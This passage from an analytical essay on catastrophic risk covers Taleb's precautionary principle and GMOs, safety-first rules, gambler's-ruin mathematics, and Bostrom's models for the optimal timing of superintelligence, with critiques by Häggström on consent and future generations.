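Pettigrew extends the argument to donors who don't mind risk themselves. He imagines that the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to try a dangerous stretch below the summit. If the leader falls, they all fall. Five of the climbers would go on and three would turn back, although all eight are equally eager to reach the summit and equally afraid of injury. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who risks harm to others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, so a donor acting on their behalf may have to choose as a risk-averse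 donor would.

One reply is that a happy future would contain art, science and other achievements valuable beyond the pleasure they bring, while a miserable future would have no equally bad counterpart. At k = 1.5, the donor switches to the Happy Future Fund if these achievements make the long happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. At k = 1.6, the donor doesn't switch even if they make it eight times as valuable.

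The conclusion also holds whatever the starting probability of extinction is. It is less secure if both charities spend some of the money on making a long future more likely to be happy than miserable. In that case, a donor with k = 1.5 soon prefers the Happy Future Fund, though a much more cautious donor still doesn't.

Pettigrew doesn't want anyone to act on this result. He expects many readers to take it as a sign that something is wrong with longtermist values or with utilitarian ethics, and he stays neutral on which conclusion to draw.

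His numbers give another reason not to act on it. If the long miserable future has a probability of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the donor with k = 1.5 should support the Happy Future Fund after all. Nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery to within a factor of ten, so a donor who follows this rule would have to guess whether to prolong or end human history.

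## The case for avoiding ruin before anything else

The planners in Jones's model all accept some chance of extinction if they are offered enough extra consumption or enough extra years of life. People who put avoiding ruin first think no such gain can justify that risk, because a loss that nobody can ever recover from doesn't belong in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The best-known statement of this view is the 2014 paper *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Taleb wrote it with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and the complex-systems researchers Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. Taleb is a former options trader known for *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events.

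Governments adopted an earlier version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Taleb and his co-authors propose a version that is much stricter but covers far fewer cases. It requires anyone who wants to do something that might severely harm the public to show with near-certainty that it is safe, but only if the harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction.

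### From a small risk to a prohibition

Small risks of ruin accumulate when people take them repeatedly. Suppose an action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, which looks tolerable. Anyone who accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. The chance of surviving falls to one half after about 6,900 such actions, and to less than 1% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

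They then measure harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts. A flood does damage for a few years, but extinction lasts forever, so its total harm is infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss. They assume the possible gains are finite, so no benefit can outweigh the risk. The expected loss is infinite even for someone who thinks the risk is probably zero, but isn't sure.

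People can't learn about ruin by trial and error, because the evidence comes too late to act on. A clean record is weak evidence of safety, since a Russian roulette player who has survived several pulls of the trigger has no reason to think the gun is empty. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to act.

A distinction between local and systemic harm keeps the argument from forbidding almost everything. A person who crosses the road at the wrong moment doesn't cause everyone else to be run over, and others may learn from the mistake. But in a tightly connected system, one failure sets off more, as in the financial crisis of 2008. Taleb and colleagues think that by studying the connections, analysts can often tell whether a harm could spread, even if they can't estimate its probability. They also ask whether the harm has *thin tails*, meaning that the total comes from many small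 events, as with road deaths, or *fat tails*, meaning that a single event can outweigh all the others, as with pandemics. People should go on weighing costs and benefits unless a harm is both systemic and fat-tailed, in which case precaution is required.

The argument from accumulation is separate from the argument from infinite loss, and is by far the better one. It is a reason not to make a habit of accepting small risks, and it doesn't rely on infinities. The appeal to infinite loss is meant to rule out even a single exposure, but the same sum makes any permanent benefit infinite too, along with any trivial harm that never ends. The neurologist Steven Novella asked in The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) whether every permanent harm, however small, counts as infinite. Taleb and colleagues sensibly restrict their claim to the complete destruction of a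 system, or of an irreplaceable part of one, but this restriction doesn't follow from their way of measuring harm.

### Reactors and maize

Taleb and colleagues tried the principle on two technologies. They judged that nuclear energy in small amounts falls outside it. A meltdown can do great damage, but the damage stays in one region and engineers have studied it for decades, so governments can compare costs and benefits. In large quantities, nuclear energy might carry some unseen global risk, and precaution would then apply. (Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry body had paid him for lectures in 2011.)

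Genetically modified crops, by contrast, fall "squarely" under the principle. The plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can separate them afterward. They reach almost everyone, since about 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States in 2014 were genetically modified. Farmers also plant single varieties over huge areas, so one hidden flaw could cause damage everywhere at once. Taleb and colleagues consider traditional breeding different in kind because it changes plants slowly and locally, and bad variants die out before they spread. They dismiss the argument that modified crops prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

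Biologists and science writers objected strongly. In *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, Tagliabue (2015) called the comparison with nuclear energy "bewildering" and complained that the precautionary principle had changed its meaning. In the Rio version, uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a danger, while in Taleb's it is a reason to forbid an action until somebody proves it safe. Parts of the letter are unfair. Tagliabue accuses Taleb and his co-authors of calling nuclear holocaust a local risk, when they were discussing power stations, and leaves out what they wrote about large-scale nuclear energy.

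Tagliabue is more persuasive on the crops themselves. He describes two potatoes that lack the same kind of starch, one produced by splicing genes and the other by inducing mutations. Only the spliced potato would fall under the principle, though neither has the long history of natural selection that is supposed to make traditional crops safe. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, who wrote *The Precautionary Principle*, reply on their project page that by GMOs they mean only transgenic organisms, which carry genes transferred from elsewhere, and that these are a distinct class of risk. This answers the complaint that the category is vague but doesn't explain why the principle should treat the two potatoes differently.

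A more basic problem is that something can spread everywhere without destroying everything. Syrup from modified maize reaches millions of people, but it is the same as syrup from ordinary maize. Parrott Lab, a crop research group at the University of Georgia, reconstructs the feared disaster as a chain of events in which a gene escapes into other crops, farmers all over the world plant the result, a new disease wipes it out and humanity starves. The lab thinks this scenario ignores basic biology. The risk writer David Ropeik points out that none of the studies Taleb and colleagues cite predicts anything like ruin (extracts in *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, on the advocacy site Genetic Literacy Project).

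Novella makes a similar point with falls. A person who falls one foot a hundred times will probably be fine, but a single fall of a hundred feet may kill them. He thinks new crops are like the short falls, since invasive species do more damage than modified crops, and even then the ecosystem settles into a new balance. Taleb and colleagues agree that small harms don't add up in this way, but argue that small chances of total harm do. They therefore disagree with Novella about whether each new crop brings a small harm or a small chance of an enormous one, which probability theory can't settle.

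Taleb and colleagues reply to biologists that nobody consults a carpenter about the odds at roulette. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked this reply and was generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective (Gelman 2015). But the comparison works only once everyone agrees that ruin is possible. Finding out whether a crop could cause ruin requires understanding its biology, so biologists have to be consulted.

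None of this refutes the precautionary principle. *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* describes genetic modification as a subplot that was absent from the first version, and a person could accept the principle while concluding that its defenders wrongly classed the crops as a risk of ruin. But the verdict depends on that classification, since the principle forbids anything classed as a risk of ruin and leaves everything else to an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits. Two intelligent groups classified the same maize in opposite ways.

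### Ten technologies

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a similar distinction in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a March 2023 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and classed AI among the dangerous gambles.

Alexander thinks that excessive caution about nuclear power and new housing did great harm, and that a world that invents things and sometimes gets hurt is much better than one that never tries. He writes that technology is a great bet, "but you never bet everything you've got on a bet, even when it's great," and pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking 100%.

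He compares two histories. In one, people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. Some fail and kill people, but the survivors keep the benefits of the technologies that went well and end up richer and safer. In the other, people try ten technologies like AI at the same odds, and anyone survives only if all ten go well. The chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance of extinction is therefore 1,023 in 1,024, which is also the chance that at least one technology succeeds in the first history. Each technology has the same odds in both histories, but in the second a single failure cancels all the successes.

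This example illustrates very well why failures that end everything need separate treatment, but as an argument against AI it depends on the 50% figure. If each technology carried a 0.1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 99%. One of Alexander's readers asked where the 1,023 came from. Another said that opponents of nuclear power had probably been about as worried as Alexander was about AI, so he needed to show that their fears were unreasonable at the time and that his weren't. Others denied that AI research is a single bet.

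Alexander leaves open how large a risk of destroying the world has to be before it is too large. He grants that every technology carries some such risk, even the first vaccination, which might conceivably have created a pathogen that killed everybody. He says that these risks need different treatment from ordinary ones, not that people should never take them. The Kelly rule doesn't supply a threshold either, because it forbids staking everything on any bet that can lose, however small the chance of losing.

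### No option is free of risk

Somebody who takes the infinite penalty literally can't answer that question either. As with the logarithm of zero, every option with any risk of extinction gets the same score, minus infinity, and no option is free of risk. Even a government that refuses every new technology still faces the risk from existing nuclear weapons.

Banning a technology can also be a mistake. A blight could conceivably destroy every ordinary cereal and spare an engineered one that had been banned. If there is any chance that this would end humanity, the ban also has an infinite expected loss.

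Pascal's wager has the same defect. As *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* explains, many religions promise eternal bliss to their own believers and eternal punishment to everyone else, so infinite stakes support incompatible choices. Taleb and colleagues deny that their principle has anything to do with the wager. Their main defense against the wager's problem is the claim that some risks are "practically of probability zero". The Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so they think we can ignore the chance that another of the usual kind will end life.

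That is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with treating the harm as infinite, because infinity times even a negligible probability is still infinity. Taleb and colleagues also write that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ "is not quite worrisome". That is hard to dispute, but it requires either ignoring risks below some threshold or treating ruin as a finite harm. So they don't seem to believe in the infinite penalty themselves, at least when the probabilities are small enough.

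Another way out is to treat action and inaction differently. Taleb and colleagues warn that interventions meant to prevent a catastrophe may create new systemic risks, and they would rather remove a dangerous activity than add a protective one. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019) objects that they never answer the physicist David Deutsch, who rejects this kind of precaution as "blind pessimism". But according to LSE's *Risky Business*, Taleb and colleagues hold that precaution can also justify action, such as doing more research or adopting one technology in place of another. Once action and inaction can both lead to ruin, somebody has to compare the two probabilities, and the infinite penalty makes that comparison pointless.

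### Three repairs

Suppose a government must choose one of two policies. The cautious policy carries a 1% risk of extinction and otherwise leaves life as it is. The ambitious policy carries a 1.1% risk and otherwise brings great benefits, such as an end to most diseases.

One repair is to choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin and consider benefits only to break ties. The government then picks the cautious policy, however large the benefits of the ambitious one. Kirk (2026) defends this rule in *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*. He notes that if failure is intolerable, either all options that carry any risk of it become indistinguishable or their other merits stop counting.

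Kirk presents this as a matter of logic rather than taste. His proof assumes that a ranking must not depend on the value anyone assigns to the time after failure, on the grounds that the game has ended and any such value is arbitrary. That may be reasonable for a game, but for extinction it assumes away the main question of how bad it would be if nobody existed. Utilitarians have an answer to that question, though it may be wrong.

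Kirk's ordering can also give absurd results. He compares plans by their chance of surviving the first period, then the second, and so on, and the earliest difference decides. A plan with a 99.9% chance of surviving this year and no chance of surviving the next therefore ranks above one with a 99.8% chance of surviving this year and no danger afterwards. He also claims that the ordering matches the result of letting the penalty for failure grow without limit, but the penalty he defines would favour the second plan. He allows other measures of survival, and ranking plans by their chance of surviving for good avoids the absurdity.

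Even with that fixed, the rule is too demanding. Two options will hardly ever have exactly the same probability of extinction, so their benefits will hardly ever matter. If giving up all medicine, travel and music lowered the risk by one in a billion, the government would have to give them up.

A second repair caps the probability of ruin and lets people pursue benefits as long as they stay below the cap. It is one of the "safety-first" rules that began with the economist A. D. Roy in 1952. Roy's own rule minimizes the probability of disaster instead of capping it. His investor names a disastrous level of return and picks the portfolio least likely to fall below it. Suppose disaster means losing more than 12%, and returns follow a bell curve. A fund with an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10% falls that low about 2.3% of the time. A fund with an average of 5% and a standard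 deviation of 9% does so about 2.9% of the time. Roy's investor picks the more volatile fund, because its higher average return keeps it further from disaster. A richer civilization isn't automatically further from extinction, so Roy's rule applied to our two policies is the same as the first repair, and it requires the government to choose the cautious policy.

Later economists added the cap. In *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, Roumasset (2023) argues that a related model, lexicographic safety first, explains poor rice growers' choices better than expected utility does. Putting safety first has a clear appeal for a family that would starve if one harvest failed and otherwise wants a good harvest.

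With a cap of 2%, both policies qualify and the government picks the ambitious one. With a cap of 1.05%, only the cautious policy qualifies. With a cap of 0.5%, neither does, and the government needs a further rule, presumably to take the lower risk. The choice therefore depends on the cap, but the rule doesn't include a way to set it. A cap on each decision also lets risk accumulate. Thirty-five decisions that each use the full 2% leave slightly less than an even chance of survival, so a cap ought to cover the total risk, but then one generation can use up the risk allowance that the next was counting on.

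The remaining repair is to give catastrophe a large but finite penalty. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety (2020)*, an analysis of dangerous technologies, includes one in its formula for a technology's expected cost, which is the expected cost if no catastrophe happens plus a catastrophe premium multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. A bigger premium makes the chooser more careful, and the chooser can still compare any two options.

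For the two policies the sum is short. Count the value of humanity's future under the cautious policy, if humanity survives, as 1, and extinction as 0. Let b be what the ambitious policy adds. The government should choose the ambitious policy if

0.989 × (1 + b) > 0.99,

which means that b must be more than about 0.001. The benefits have to be worth at least a thousandth of everything that extinction would destroy.

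| Rule | Which policy it selects |
|---|---|
| Infinite penalty | no ranking |
| Lowest probability of ruin | cautious |
| Cap of 2% | ambitious |
| Cap of 1.05% | cautious |
| Cap of 0.5% | neither |
| Finite penalty | ambitious if its benefits exceed about a thousandth of what extinction would destroy |

An end to most diseases for all future people would surely pass that test. But suppose the benefits reached only people now alive, and humanity would otherwise last for 10,000 equally large generations. The benefits would then have to be worth about ten times the total value of the present generation's lives, so the cautious policy would win. People can disagree about these figures, but the figures are relevant to the choice. If the penalty keeps rising, eventually no benefit can make up for the extra tenth of a percentage point of risk, which leads back to the first repair.

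Of the three, the finite penalty is the most defensible statement of what matters, but a cap may work better as an instruction to officials. The people who want to build a technology usually supply the estimates of its benefits, and they may profit from it long before any disaster. Taleb and colleagues make this complaint about executives at the seed company Monsanto, who are accountable for quarterly profits. A cap keeps inflated benefit estimates from influencing the decision, although the same people may also understate the risk.

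### What remains without the infinity

Dropping the infinite penalty weakens the position less than one might expect. Taleb and colleagues are right that destroying all of something is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. A population that grows by 1% a year needs about eleven years to recover from losing a tenth of its members, and about 230 years to recover from losing nine-tenths. If it loses everyone, it never recovers, and all later generations are lost too. A finite penalty can reflect this difference, provided whoever sets it counts those generations.

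The point about evidence also holds. Suppose that people have introduced fifty powerful technologies and none has destroyed them. If each had carried a 1% risk, they would still have had about a 60% chance of surviving all fifty, so they can't tell from this record whether the risk was 1% or zero. Had one of the technologies destroyed them, nobody would be left to examine the record. It's reasonable to sell most products first and correct mistakes later, but a technology that might kill everyone has to be tested before people are exposed to it. It's fair to ask those who want to go ahead to pay for the testing and show their results.

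Uncertainty about the odds should also make people more careful here. Novella imagines a fusion experiment that would give the world cheap, clean power but has a one in a trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would run the experiment, and if the penalty for losing the Earth is finite, he may well be right. But the calculation behind the one in a trillion figure could be wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that it is wrong, and the risk in that case is one in 10,000, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of one in ten million. That is 100,000 times the risk Novella would accept, and checking the calculation would be worth a considerable delay.

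## The case for gambling when standing still is dangerous

A delay has little downside only if nothing terrible can happen in the meantime. Novella's physicists could spend years checking their calculation because the Earth would still be there when they finished. Casino models of risk similarly assume that a gambler who dislikes the odds can stop playing and keep the money.

Some people defend taking large risks with AI by arguing that refusing them is also a gamble, possibly with worse odds. Nuclear war or an engineered plague might destroy civilization while it waits, and everyone now alive will die of something unless medicine improves enormously.

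### A gambler who needs the money

A bet that pays even money and wins 40% of the time loses an average of 20 cents per dollar staked, so neither a Kelly bettor nor a risk-neutral bettor would take it. But if a gambler with $25 must pay a violent creditor $100 by morning, and the creditor won't take less, keeping the $25 is as bad as losing it.

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how such a gambler should play. *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article by Siegrist named after their book, explains the result. When the odds are unfair, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target than *bold play*, which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. From $25, the bold player needs to win twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.4², or 16%.

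The *gambler's ruin* formula gives the chance for someone who makes small bets of a fixed size. Let p be the chance of winning a bet, q = 1 − p the chance of losing it, and f(x) the chance of reaching a target of a dollars from x dollars with $1 bets. After one bet the gambler has either x + 1 or x − 1 dollars, so

f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1),

which rearranges to

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) × [f(x) − f(x − 1)].

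Each extra dollar therefore raises the chance of success by q/p times as much as the dollar before it. The chance is zero with no money and 1 at the target, so adding up these steps gives

f(x) = ((q/p)^x − 1)/((q/p)^a − 1).

If each bet is fair, a gambler who starts with $x reaches $a with probability x/a. If the chance of winning each bet is 40%, q/p is 1.5, and a gambler who starts with $25 and bets $1 at a time reaches $100 about 6 times in 10^14. Even a gambler who starts with $75 reaches $100 about 4 times in 100,000.

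| Strategy, starting with $25 of the $100 | 40% chance per bet | 60% chance per bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 16% | 36% |
| $25 bets | 12% | 42% |
| $5 bets | 0.2% | 87% |
| $1 bets | about 6 in 10^14 | more than 99.99% |

Boldness helps at bad odds because it reduces the total amount staked. The gambler finishes with either $100 or nothing, so the chance of success is the expected final sum divided by $100. Bold play stakes $25 and then, 40% of the time, another $50, which makes $45 on average. Each dollar staked loses 20 cents on average, so bold play costs $9 and leaves an expected $16, which means a 16% chance of success. Someone making $1 bets places about 125 of them on average and loses almost the whole $25. If the chance of winning each bet is 60%, each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so the gambler does better by staking many dollars in small amounts.

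Siegrist describes infinitely many strategies that do as well as bold play at bad odds, some of which begin with much smaller bets. Chen (2012) considers a casino with inflation, in which the target keeps rising while the gambler plays. Bold play is still best there for even-money bets but not always at other odds, even though one would expect a rising target to make speed even more valuable.

### From the casino to civilization

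For a civilization, ruin is extinction. The target is a condition in which extinction is no longer a serious danger, perhaps because people live on many planets or have reliable defences against every weapon they know how to make. The game is unfavourable if each decade of cautious progress creates more danger than it removes, and favourable if it removes more than it creates.

Dubins and Savage's theorem can't be used to determine whether a civilization's odds are good or bad, and wrongly assuming they are bad does more harm than wrongly assuming they are good. Suppose the gambler with $25 must choose between bold play and $1 bets without knowing whether the chance of winning each bet is 40% or 60%. If it is 40%, choosing $1 bets gives up a 16% chance of success, but if it is 60%, choosing bold play cuts the chance of success from near certainty to 36%. Bold play is therefore better only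 if the gambler is more than 80% sure that the chance is 40%.

The casino theorem also assumes that anything short of the target is worthless, which is true of the gambler's $25 but not of civilization. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, a civilization that never reaches safety still lasts a thousand years on average, and billions of people live good lives in that time. The gambler loses money only by betting, while a civilization is in danger whether it acts or not. It therefore has to decide when to take its big risk as well as how big that risk should be, and the theorem doesn't cover timing.

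### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which opponents often use. A patient with advanced heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk accumulates. An operation might kill them at once or give them many healthy years. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases.

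His simplest model counts only the people alive today and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he supposes, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability R, it raises life expectancy when

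(1 − R) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any R below about 97%. Longer lives account for this high figure, much as halving the death rate did in Jones's model. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

When readers took the 97% to mean that Bostrom found such a risk acceptable, he replied that it is only the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy under the model's assumptions. The paper states that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions."

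Most people would rather add ten years to a life that would otherwise last 30 years than to one that would last 1,390. Bostrom represents this with the γ family of utility functions, applied to years of life instead of consumption. Bostrom's middle value, based on studies by health economists, is γ = 0.26, which makes utility proportional to years raised to the power 0.74. On its own, this lowers the cutoff only to

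1 − (40/1,400)^0.74,

or about 93%.

A γ of 0.26 is probably too little curvature. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Someone with γ = 0.26 would refuse that flip but accept the same prize at a 40% risk of immediate death, which most people would surely refuse too. Someone who would risk at most 10% for the doubling has a γ of about 0.85, which gives a cutoff of about 42% in the simple model.

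Discounting has a much larger effect than Bostrom's γ. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18 of today's years, and the long one only about 33.

| What the decision-maker counts | Value without superintelligence | Value if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 | 40 years | 1,400 years | 93% |
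| Years discounted at 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% |
| Discounted, and later life is twice as good | 18 | 65 | 72% |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 | 18 | 65 | 61% |

All these figures are still enormous by the standards of ordinary safety policy. They are also based on an artificial choice, because nobody has to decide between launching today and never launching.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer but leaves people exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. The model compares *state risk*, which builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, with *transition risk*, which people take once, when they leave that situation.

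Let h be the background hazard, the yearly chance of a disaster that superintelligence would have prevented, and let R(t) be the risk of a launch at time t. Success requires surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch itself. The chance of both is

e^(−ht) × (1 − R(t)).

One more year of waiting lowers the launch risk, which is a gain. But it also carries a chance h that a background disaster strikes first, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. So the cost of waiting is h × (1 − R), and the best moment to launch comes when the two are equal:

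yearly fall in R = h × (1 − R).

Suppose the risk R falls at a steady proportional rate s, so that it falls by s × R each year. The decision-maker should then launch as soon as R drops to h/(h + s).

If launch risk starts at 20% and halves every ten years, s is about 0.069 and the risk falls by about 1.4 percentage points in the first year. A hazard of 0.1% a year reduces the overall chance of survival by only 0.08 points in that year, so waiting is clearly worthwhile, and it remains so for about 38 years. A hazard of 2.5% reduces it by 2 points, so the best time to launch is now.

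| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of surviving both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38 years | 1.4% | 95% |
| 1% | 7 years | 13% | 82% |
| 2.5% | none | 20% | 80% |

The 2.5% figure is ordinary mortality, one death a year for every 40 people. It is the right hazard to use if the goal is for people alive today to see superintelligence. Humanity replaces the people who die, so the goal of human survival requires a different hazard. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, launching now cuts humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 80%.

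The same applies to governments. A country that fears being destroyed in a war faces a higher hazard than humanity does, so it has reason to launch earlier than would be best for everyone else.

The rule depends on two further assumptions. The first is that safety research won't speed up later. If it will, waiting may be worthwhile even while research is slow. The second is that nothing else will remove the background hazard. If the hazard never falls, humanity will eventually die out unless it launches, so the rule always ends in a launch, however dangerous the AI. But people may never need to take that risk if they can make themselves safe in some other way.

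Bostrom's formula for undiscounted years of life is the same rule with a small correction for deaths after a successful launch. The waits below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are for a launch that would have a 50% risk of killing everyone if it happened today. Each column keeps the assumptions of the one before it.

| Yearly reduction in launch risk | Years of life only | 3% discounting | Later life twice as good | γ = 0.26 | Risk at launch in the last case |
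|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | never launch | launch now | launch now | 50% |
| 1% | launch now | 29 years | launch now | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

In the first column, the wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research hardly reduces the risk, waiting lowers it too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if research reduces it very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting lengthens the wait when progress is slow, because it reduces the value of the centuries to come. But it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

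The best launch date for a person depends on their age. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year and nobody discounts the future, someone with ten years left to live does best if the launch happens once the risk falls below about 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to about 13%. Bostrom adds that sick and poor people also have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

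### Fast, then slow

Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to become possible only when researchers have the finished system. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away, and until then research cuts the risk by 5% a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause before launch is about 16 months. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to build the system immediately and then pause for the same 16 months.

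In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, and the developers learn about it from unreliable tests. The best launch date then depends on the results, so the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing.

The fast-then-slow plan depends on the pause. In the five-year scenario, someone who hurries and then pauses launches at a risk of about 26%, compared with about 20% for someone who pauses without having hurried. Getting there five years sooner therefore adds about six points of risk. But someone who hurries and then finds that they can't pause launches at a risk of 50%, compared with about 39% if they had taken the full five years.

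A forced launch is plausible. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, much less than 16. He prefers a pause in which the leader uses up its lead, because it ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He is warier of government bans, which might come too early, push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. Computing hardware might also keep improving during a ban, so that AI would advance abruptly once it ended. These dangers are real, but hurrying also has dangers that the timing models leave out, including the possibility that it makes rivals hurry too.

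### Whose deaths count

Readers on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper objected most strongly to counting only people who already exist. One of them started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, the 97% cutoff also covers a deal in which superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. This deal and the original gamble are equally good in the simple model. Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous, yet the gamble is worse for anyone who cares at all about later generations, because the deal leaves about 240 million people who could rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody.

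Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology advance, even if the numbers match. He added that the certain deal would produce extreme inequality, which many people mind even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. These are reasons to think the certain deal is worse than it looks on the numbers alone, but they don't make the original gamble any better for the generations that would never exist.

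The mathematician Olle Häggström was surprised that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, because Bostrom's earlier papers helped found longtermism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a striking case for speed while preparing an excuse. If anyone calls the paper reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first. According to a note at the top of the online version of Bostrom's paper, he had planned to cover future generations too, but put this off to keep the length down and may never do it.

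In the forum discussion, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the narrow perspective all things considered. He regards it as one part of a sensible moral view, worth studying separately, and noted that his older papers had studied the other part. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. A critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that hardly anyone is indifferent.

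The critic is right, and a small concern for the future changes the answer considerably. Take a 50% launch risk that falls by 5% a year. By Bostrom's formula, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and they can expect about 774 years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years to protect later generations, they can wait about 22 years, and the risk falls to 16%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and puts the background hazard at 0.1% a year, should wait about 64 years, until the risk is below 2%.

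The surgery analogy has the same limitation. It fits each person's own prospects, because every individual will die without treatment, but as far as anyone knows, humanity has no such illness. Bostrom mentions other threats to humanity's survival and expects them to grow, but the urgency in his models comes from old age and disease.

Several forum readers thought Bostrom had also overlooked other treatments, since doctors might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence or preserve people's brains until someone can revive them. Under the simple timing rule, with a 20% risk that halves every ten years, a tenfold drop in ordinary mortality moves the best launch date from now to about 25 years from now. Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait, and he models a sharp fall in mortality. But he doubts that such treatments will come quickly, and he told the forum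 that few people have signed up for brain preservation even though it may already work. He doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is, although at slow rates of progress the best date depends heavily on it.

### Consent

A patient normally decides whether to have an operation, but in Bostrom's models a planner decides for everybody by adding up years of life. Häggström objects that people also want other things, such as a future for humanity after they are gone. He guesses that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but only for those already alive. He thinks this concern roughly cancels out, because the old want more time taken for their grandchildren's sake and the young want a cure in time for their grandparents.

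People who accept the basic argument still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate a 2% risk of extinction from AI, because other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might remove them. In the timing model, if the risk from launching halves every ten years and the background hazard is about 0.14% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 2%. Häggström won't name his own limit, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he puts above 10%.

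Since people's limits differ, somebody has to decide whose limit applies. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Passengers who refuse lose five minutes, whereas a patient who refuses the surgery in Bostrom's analogy dies. In both analogies the people at risk get to choose, but the heads of AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

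Häggström asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his later essay, he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't want to give each person a veto, because that would prohibit almost every large project. He complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

A ban would also impose a risk on people who hadn't agreed to it. A dying patient who would accept a 20% chance of disaster for a chance of a cure can't take that gamble if everyone else votes to wait. A vote would at least let the old and sick argue their case against the young and healthy. But future generations can't vote, and they would gain nothing from an early launch because they will be born after the wait is over.

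## Whether the risk is run once or many times

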